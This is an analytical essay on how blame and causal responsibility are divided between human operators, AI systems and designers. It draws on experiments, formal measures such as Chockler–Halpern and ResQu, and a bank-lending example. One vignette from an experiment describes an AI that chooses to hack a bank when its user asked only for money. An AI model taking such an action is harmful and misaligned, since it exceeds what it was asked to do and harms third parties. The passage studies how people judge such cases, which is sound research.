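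When participants must divide 100 points of blame, their answers cannot reveal a responsibility gap, because the points add up to 100 even if a participant thinks nobody did anything wrong. The answers also cannot show that more than one party is fully to blame. Separate ratings can show either result. In Carro and Lagnado's fourth study, the average blame ratings for Henry, the AI and the developer added up to 187 when Henry had asked only for money. But separate ratings are harder to interpret, because a 45 may be mild criticism from one person and serious criticism from another. The fifth study suggests that people partly divide the blame even when they do not have to.

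The studies also differed in how much participants knew. In the lending stories, they had to guess who had made the mistake, and many probably assumed that the bank employee had the final say. In the hacking stories, they knew who had chosen the crime, which may help explain why they blamed an AI that had decided to rob a bank more than they blamed the man who had asked it for money.

Nyilasy and colleagues asked only about harm, as did Carro and Lagnado, while the other two studies included good outcomes. Longin and colleagues found that AI assistants received more credit than blame. Averaging over good and bad outcomes can therefore make an AI seem more responsible than it would in a study of harm alone.

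Responsibility ratings also depend on whether people are judging themselves or someone else. When the teammate was an AI, people gave themselves about eight points fewer than they gave Jo. Dong and Bocian, cited by Nyilasy and colleagues, found that people attribute moral responsibility to AI for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's. Participants would probably assign more responsibility to the AI in a study where more of them judged their own mistakes. But this cannot be the main reason for the disagreement, because Nyilasy's participants took more than half of the responsibility themselves in Studies 3 and 4.

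The type of task may explain some of the remaining differences between the studies' findings. A bank employee has a professional duty to assess loans properly, but someone who uses an AI for an everyday decision may have no such duty. The studies differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show how much the type of task matters.

### Popular blame and juries

Courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm, as Carro and Lagnado point out, so the intuitions in these experiments may also influence juries. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* divided the fault between the driver and Tesla, much as Nyilasy's participants divided responsibility with a slider, but a jury cannot assign a share to Autopilot.

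This makes it difficult to predict a verdict from ratings that include the machine. Suppose a jury had to divide the fault for the bank hacking between Henry and the developer, starting from ratings of 36 for Henry, 68 for the AI and 82 for the developer. Henry's share would be about 31% if jurors ignored the AI's rating, 19% if they transferred all of it to the developer, and 56% if they transferred all of it to Henry. Carro and Lagnado's experiments do not show which of these approaches jurors would take. Real jurors also hear evidence from both sides, receive instructions on the law and discuss the case with one another.

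Lawyers might still be able to use these findings. Henry's lawyer, for example, could describe the AI as several separate components, since participants who read such a description gave Henry an average blame rating of 28, compared with 50 among those who read the other story. But Henry made the same request and knew the same things in both stories, so he deserved the same blame in both, and at least one of the averages must be too high or too low.

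Popular judgements are more useful as evidence when they depend on morally relevant facts. Participants blamed Henry more when he ordered a crime, as almost any philosopher would. Jurors may judge the loan officer much less fairly if nobody tells them that a second department reverses her overrides.

Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the tendency to hold the human responsible might prevent responsibility gaps, but they warn that it could also lead to unfair blame. The warning is more persuasive, because blaming an officer who was not at fault leaves the gap unfilled and makes her a moral crumple zone. They recommend that organisations record who has the authority to override a system and how each decision was made. With such records, the officer's lawyer could show the jury every refusal the officer had tried to stop.

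## How much the operator contributes to the outcome

Records of who overrode what would also let a statistician estimate how much the officer affected the refusals. The estimate would measure her causal responsibility, but it would not by itself show that she deserves blame. Computer scientists and engineers have proposed several ways to calculate causal responsibility, which can give very different results for the same officer.

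### How close an act came to being decisive

The simplest test of whether someone caused an outcome is whether it would have been different if they had acted differently. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, point out that this test fails when a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single voter passes the test, because the candidate would have won without that person's vote, even though the 11 voters together elected him.

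Chockler and Halpern therefore ask how many other things would have to change before one person's act decided the outcome. If the smallest such number is k, that person's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). If the act was not a cause, the degree is 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more switch changed the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate had won 6–5, it would be 1 for each of his voters.

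Suppose two reviewers at the bank both approve a discriminatory refusal. If either could have blocked it alone, one reviewer's objection would have changed the outcome with no other change (k = 0), so each scores 1. If the bank's rules require both to object, one reviewer's objection would have mattered only if the other had also objected (k = 1), so each scores 1/2. The scores differ even if the reviewers read the file equally carelessly under both rules. They are also not shares of a whole, since they add up to 2 under the first rule and 1 under the second.

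The measure gives an odd result when a second department reverses the officer's overrides. If that department changed its practice, her decision would count, so she scores 1/2 for each refusal she signs, although nothing she could have done would have helped the applicant. The department is like Billy in one of Chockler and Halpern's examples. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's would have. Suzy scores 1/2 and Billy scores 0. (A cruder model that leaves out whose rock arrived first gives them 1/2 each, so the scores depend on which details the modeller includes.)

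Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which depends on what a person believed before acting. It is the average of the degrees of responsibility she would have in each situation she thought possible, weighted by how likely she thought each one was. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

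Under this definition, the delusion of agency can increase a person's blame. Suppose an officer is sure a refusal is wrong but signs it anyway, mistakenly believing that her decision is final. Her degree of blame is 1, while that of a colleague who signs it knowing about the second department is only 1/2. This is defensible, because the officer thought she could save the applicant and chose not to. But a court could also assess her by what she should have known, as Chockler and Halpern suggest for a doctor who overlooks a well-documented side effect.

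Some evidence suggests that people reason in roughly this way. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Gerstenberg and Lagnado found that Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how participants in a triangle-counting game divided responsibility within groups. The measure predicted this better than the simple test of whether one person's act made the difference.

### The uncertainty that remains

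Chockler and Halpern's measure applies to a known set of acts and a known outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, wanted a measure that designers could use before anything went wrong, averaged over many decisions. They define the operator's share as:

H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome, and Y is everything the machine contributes, including its data, analysis and recommendation. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible result by its base-2 logarithm, adding these up and reversing the sign. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain result has an entropy of 0. The top of the fraction is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains, on average, once Y is known.

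Suppose the credit model recommends lending and refusing equally often, and the officer follows either recommendation 90% of the time. Before anyone sees the recommendation, both outcomes are equally likely, so H(Z) is 1. Once we know the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47, so the officer's share is also about 0.47. If she followed the model 99% of the time, her share would be about 0.08.

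If a second department always restores the model's recommendation, the officer's share is 0, which is more sensible than Chockler and Halpern's 1/2. But the statistician has to calculate the share from the final outcomes. Using the officer's signatures instead would still give 0.47, and would repeat the mistake of managers who think her signature proves she is in control.

The measure has a serious flaw. An officer who ignores the model and flips a coin scores 1, because the recommendation doesn't help predict the outcome, while one who always does the opposite of what the model recommends scores 0, because the recommendation predicts it perfectly. Douer and Meyer avoid such cases in their calculations by assuming a rational operator who knows how good the machine is, but an auditor cannot assume this about a real officer.

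The problem also arises with less eccentric behaviour. The bank's model refuses 2,000 of 10,000 applicants, 200 of them wrongly. An officer reviews the refusals and reverses 100 of the wrong ones and no others. Her share is only about 0.08, although she has halved the number of wrongful refusals. A colleague who reversed 100 refusals at random would have the same share, but would approve only about 10 good applicants and about 90 who would not repay in full.

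The measure is more useful for testing a claim that a human makes the decisions. If the operator's share is near 0, the outcomes almost always follow from the machine's output, even if the operator has formal authority over them. A low share doesn't show that she is careless, since she may have checked every file and agreed with the machine for good reasons.

Douer and Meyer calculate that a rational operator's share in the outcome depends mainly on how well she tells good cases from bad compared with the machine. In their main example, her share falls below 20% if the machine is more than twice as good at this. Her share also depends on priorities, because she should rely less on a machine that weighs the possible mistakes differently than she does.

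### Judging a single decision

An inquiry usually concerns one disaster, and nobody can calculate entropy from a single event. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore add two measures. Their introductory example is the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to a trader's unauthorised deals in 2011. Nobody had acted on a warning from the bank's own systems, and the chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign after ignoring a warning, given how many false alarms such systems produce.

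One of the new measures concerns information. It compares what a rational person would have believed given all the available evidence with what she would have believed given only the machine's evidence, and given only the operator's. The operator scores 0 if the machine's evidence alone would have led to the same belief as all the evidence together, and 1 if her own evidence alone would have done so. An officer who saw the model's score but not the applicant's file would get 0.

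The other measure rates how reasonable her action was by comparing its expected value with that of the best available action. If she chose the best action, she scores 1, and if her choice was worse by an amount d, she scores e<sup>−d</sup>. An officer who ignored a warning from a system that was nearly always wrong could score close to 1, even if the warning turned out to be right. But the score depends on the units of d. If the officer's choice was worse by €1,000, she scores 0.37 when d is in thousands of euros and practically 0 when it is in euros. So someone has to decide how bad a €1,000 mistake is before using the formula to measure how reasonable she was.

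### Calculated, measured and felt contributions

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested whether people contribute as much as they should, and whether they know how much they contribute. Sixty students in Tel Aviv played quality inspectors at a factory. They judged whether an item was sound or defective from the height of a rectangle on a screen. The rectangles for defective items tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped. A red or green light showed a machine's verdict.

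For half of the students, the heights overlapped so much that even an ideal inspector would often be wrong. The other half had an easier task. Each student worked with a poor machine, which classified 69% of items correctly, and a good one, which classified 87% correctly. They did 100 trials with each machine, and the first 50 were mainly for practice.

The researchers calculated the share a rational inspector would have, measured the students' actual share from their choices, and asked the students to rate their own contribution from 1 to 7:

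| Student's task | Machine | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

Students with the hard task and the good machine should have left nearly everything to the machine, but their measured share was almost four times the calculated one. Douer and Meyer's analysis suggests that these students overestimated their ability compared with the machine's.

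Douer and Meyer conclude that the students judged their actual contribution quite accurately. The ratings rise and fall with the measured shares, but the researchers rescaled both before comparing them, so the comparison cannot show whether students rated their contribution too high or too low overall. If a rating of 1 means 0% and 7 means 100%, the students with the hard task and the good machine put their contribution at 25% when it was 46%, and students in all four conditions would have underestimated their contribution. People may not use the scale so literally, though, and asking them for a percentage would be a better test.

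The ratings may also reflect less self-knowledge than they seem to. In a statistical analysis, students' opinion of the machine explained more of the link between their experimental condition and how much they felt they contributed than their measured share did. They may have noticed that the machine was good and inferred that they could not have contributed much. An operator who is told that her system is excellent might make the same inference even if she often overrides it.

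The questions were about relying on the machine rather than guilt, but students also rated whether a human using the system "remains responsible for the classification process". Students with the good machine and the hard task gave this an average rating of 4.3 out of 7, compared with 2.5 for their own contribution. The two questions are too different to compare directly, but the answers suggest that people can think an operator remains responsible even when the machine does most of the classification.

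### Automation bias and the value of human review

An operator with automation bias, who relies too much on a machine's output, may act on a false alarm or miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. At the bank, the officer might sign a bad refusal because the model recommended it, or approve a loan without reading the file because the model had not flagged it.

Frequent agreement with a machine is not enough to show automation bias. If the model is right 99% of the time, an officer who agrees with it 99% of the time may be relying on it as much as she should. The bank could learn more by slipping in test files with plainly wrong recommendations and counting how many she catches. It would also have to count the good recommendations she rejects.

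*Check the box!* (2023), a paper on AI in personnel selection, discusses diffusion of responsibility as a possible cause. People unconsciously leave some of the responsibility for a shared task to their co-workers, and they do the same when they share a task with an automated system. If this is the main cause, making operators feel responsible should help.

Douer and Meyer's students made the opposite mistake and relied on the good machine too little. This may be because they had one simple task and the screen told them after every choice whether they had been right. The loan officer has a stack of files to clear and almost never learns whether someone she refused would have repaid, so she has less reason to trust her own judgement and less time to use it. This makes over-reliance more likely at a bank, though their experiment with rectangles cannot show how common it is there.

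The 2025 experiment with military cadets does not settle the matter, because in the morally difficult cases it was unclear whether the AI's advice was worse than the cadets' own judgement.

Human review can also make decisions worse. Students with the hard task and the good machine distinguished sound items from defective ones less well than the machine did alone. Their performance was equivalent to about 84% correct for an inspector who favours neither answer, compared with the machine's 87%, so they would have done better to follow the light every time. Students with the easy task and the good machine did better than the machine alone, reaching the equivalent of about 90%, though they could have reached 93% by combining the two sources of information perfectly.

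So review helps when the reviewer has information the model lacks and knows when to use it. Of the 2,000 people the bank's model refuses, 1,800 would not have repaid in full. If the officer catches 100 of the 200 wrongful refusals, she improves the decisions only if she reverses fewer than 100 of the correct ones (one in 18), assuming both mistakes are equally bad. If a bad loan does five times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, she must reverse fewer than 20 (one in 90).

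### Errors a doctor would also have made

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) try to account for what each party could be expected to know. They use a structural causal model, a set of equations that describes how each part of a system depends on the others. Changing one equation shows what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

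In one of their case studies, an AI system examines chest X-rays for pneumonia. It decides by itself when it is confident and passes uncertain cases to a doctor. Qi and colleagues compare this arrangement with one in which the doctor reads every X-ray. An error is "avoidable" if the doctor would have got the case right alone, and "inevitable" if the doctor would have made the same mistake. They assign responsibility as follows:

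| Type of error | Number | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | 73 | The AI and whoever designed the rule for consulting the doctor |
| Inevitable, doctor not consulted | 83 | The AI and whoever designed the rule for consulting the doctor |
| Inevitable, doctor consulted | 2 | The doctor |

Expected knowledge affects who is responsible for the 83 inevitable errors on which the AI did not consult the doctor. Consulting the doctor would have changed nothing, so a purely causal test would excuse the AI and the designers. Qi and colleagues hold them responsible because a trustworthy system should recognise that a human might help. This is a reasonable criticism of the rule, since nobody could know in advance which cases the doctor would get wrong, but a weaker explanation of why those 83 patients got a wrong diagnosis. Because the AI cannot answer for anything, in practice the responsibility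 would fall on the designers.

Blaming the doctor for his two errors is harder to justify. By definition, he would have made them without the AI, and nothing in the study suggests that he was careless. He may owe the patients an explanation, but the classification gives no reason to blame him.

Qi and colleagues used a stronger neural network in place of a doctor, and it could not tire or defer to a confident prediction. A real doctor might examine an X-ray the AI had passed on, see its tentative diagnosis and wrongly defer to it. Because the doctor would have made the right diagnosis alone, the error would count as avoidable, and the stated rule would assign it to the AI and the designers, however careless the doctor had been. The framework therefore handles automation bias badly, although this is one of the main ways people and AI systems make mistakes together.

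### Jane's drive to work

In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* (2024), Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg tried to predict how observers would judge responsibility for a series of decisions. Fifty participants watched 16 simulated commutes in which a woman called Jane and an AI shared the driving and failed to reach her workplace on time. Jane had information about road closures and the AI had information about traffic congestion, but neither had information about accidents. At one point in each journey, the AI asked Jane who should drive the rest of the way.

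The researchers simulated what would probably have happened if Jane had made the other choice. Their model predicts that people will hold her more responsible if that choice would probably have got her to work on time. It also takes into account how likely she was to choose it. Participants rated Jane and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100.

The model's predictions correlated strongly with the average ratings of Jane (0.83), much more so than the time she had spent driving (0.38). Average ratings of the AI correlated almost perfectly with the time it had spent driving (0.96) and less strongly with the model's predictions (0.64), although these ratings varied little between journeys. Perhaps people judge a person by what she could have chosen and a machine by how much it did. But only Jane could decide who drove in this experiment, so the difference may reflect her authority rather than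 her being human.

The evidence that people imagined the other choice is weaker than the correlation suggests. The commutes came in pairs that differed only in whether the other choice would have succeeded. Participants gave Jane only about 6.5 points more when it would have, and the uncertainty range included no difference. When the researchers analyzed each participant separately, time spent driving best predicted the ratings of 21 of the 50, and the full model best predicted those of only three. The model describes the average of several ways of judging, and few people may judge that way themselves.

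### Duties, fairness and design

None of these measures can determine who should answer for a harm. If a lifeguard and a sunbather, both strong swimmers, watch a man drown when either could have saved him, each has a degree of responsibility of 1, but only the lifeguard had the job of saving people. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and alternatives, both of which seem necessary for moral questions, and suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility".

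A low score does not necessarily reduce what someone owes, either. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle together and either rock alone would have broken it, each person scores 1/2. But as Chockler and Halpern point out, American tort law may let the owner recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money. The law does this partly for the sake of the owner, whose interests cannot be reflected in a measure of Suzy's contribution.

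The measures are also of little help in judging whether it is fair to hold the operator responsible for her share. Two officers who follow the model 90% of the time each have a share of 0.47, even if one has 20 minutes for each file and the other has 20 seconds.

The formula's largest omission is the person who designed the arrangement. Suppose a manager raises the officer's quota from 40 files a day to 400, and the officer starts following the model 99% of the time instead of 90%. Her share falls from 0.47 to 0.08. A court that treated her share as a measure of blame would blame her less without blaming the manager any more. A regulator could not solve this by requiring operators to have a minimum share, because the bank could comply by buying a worse model.
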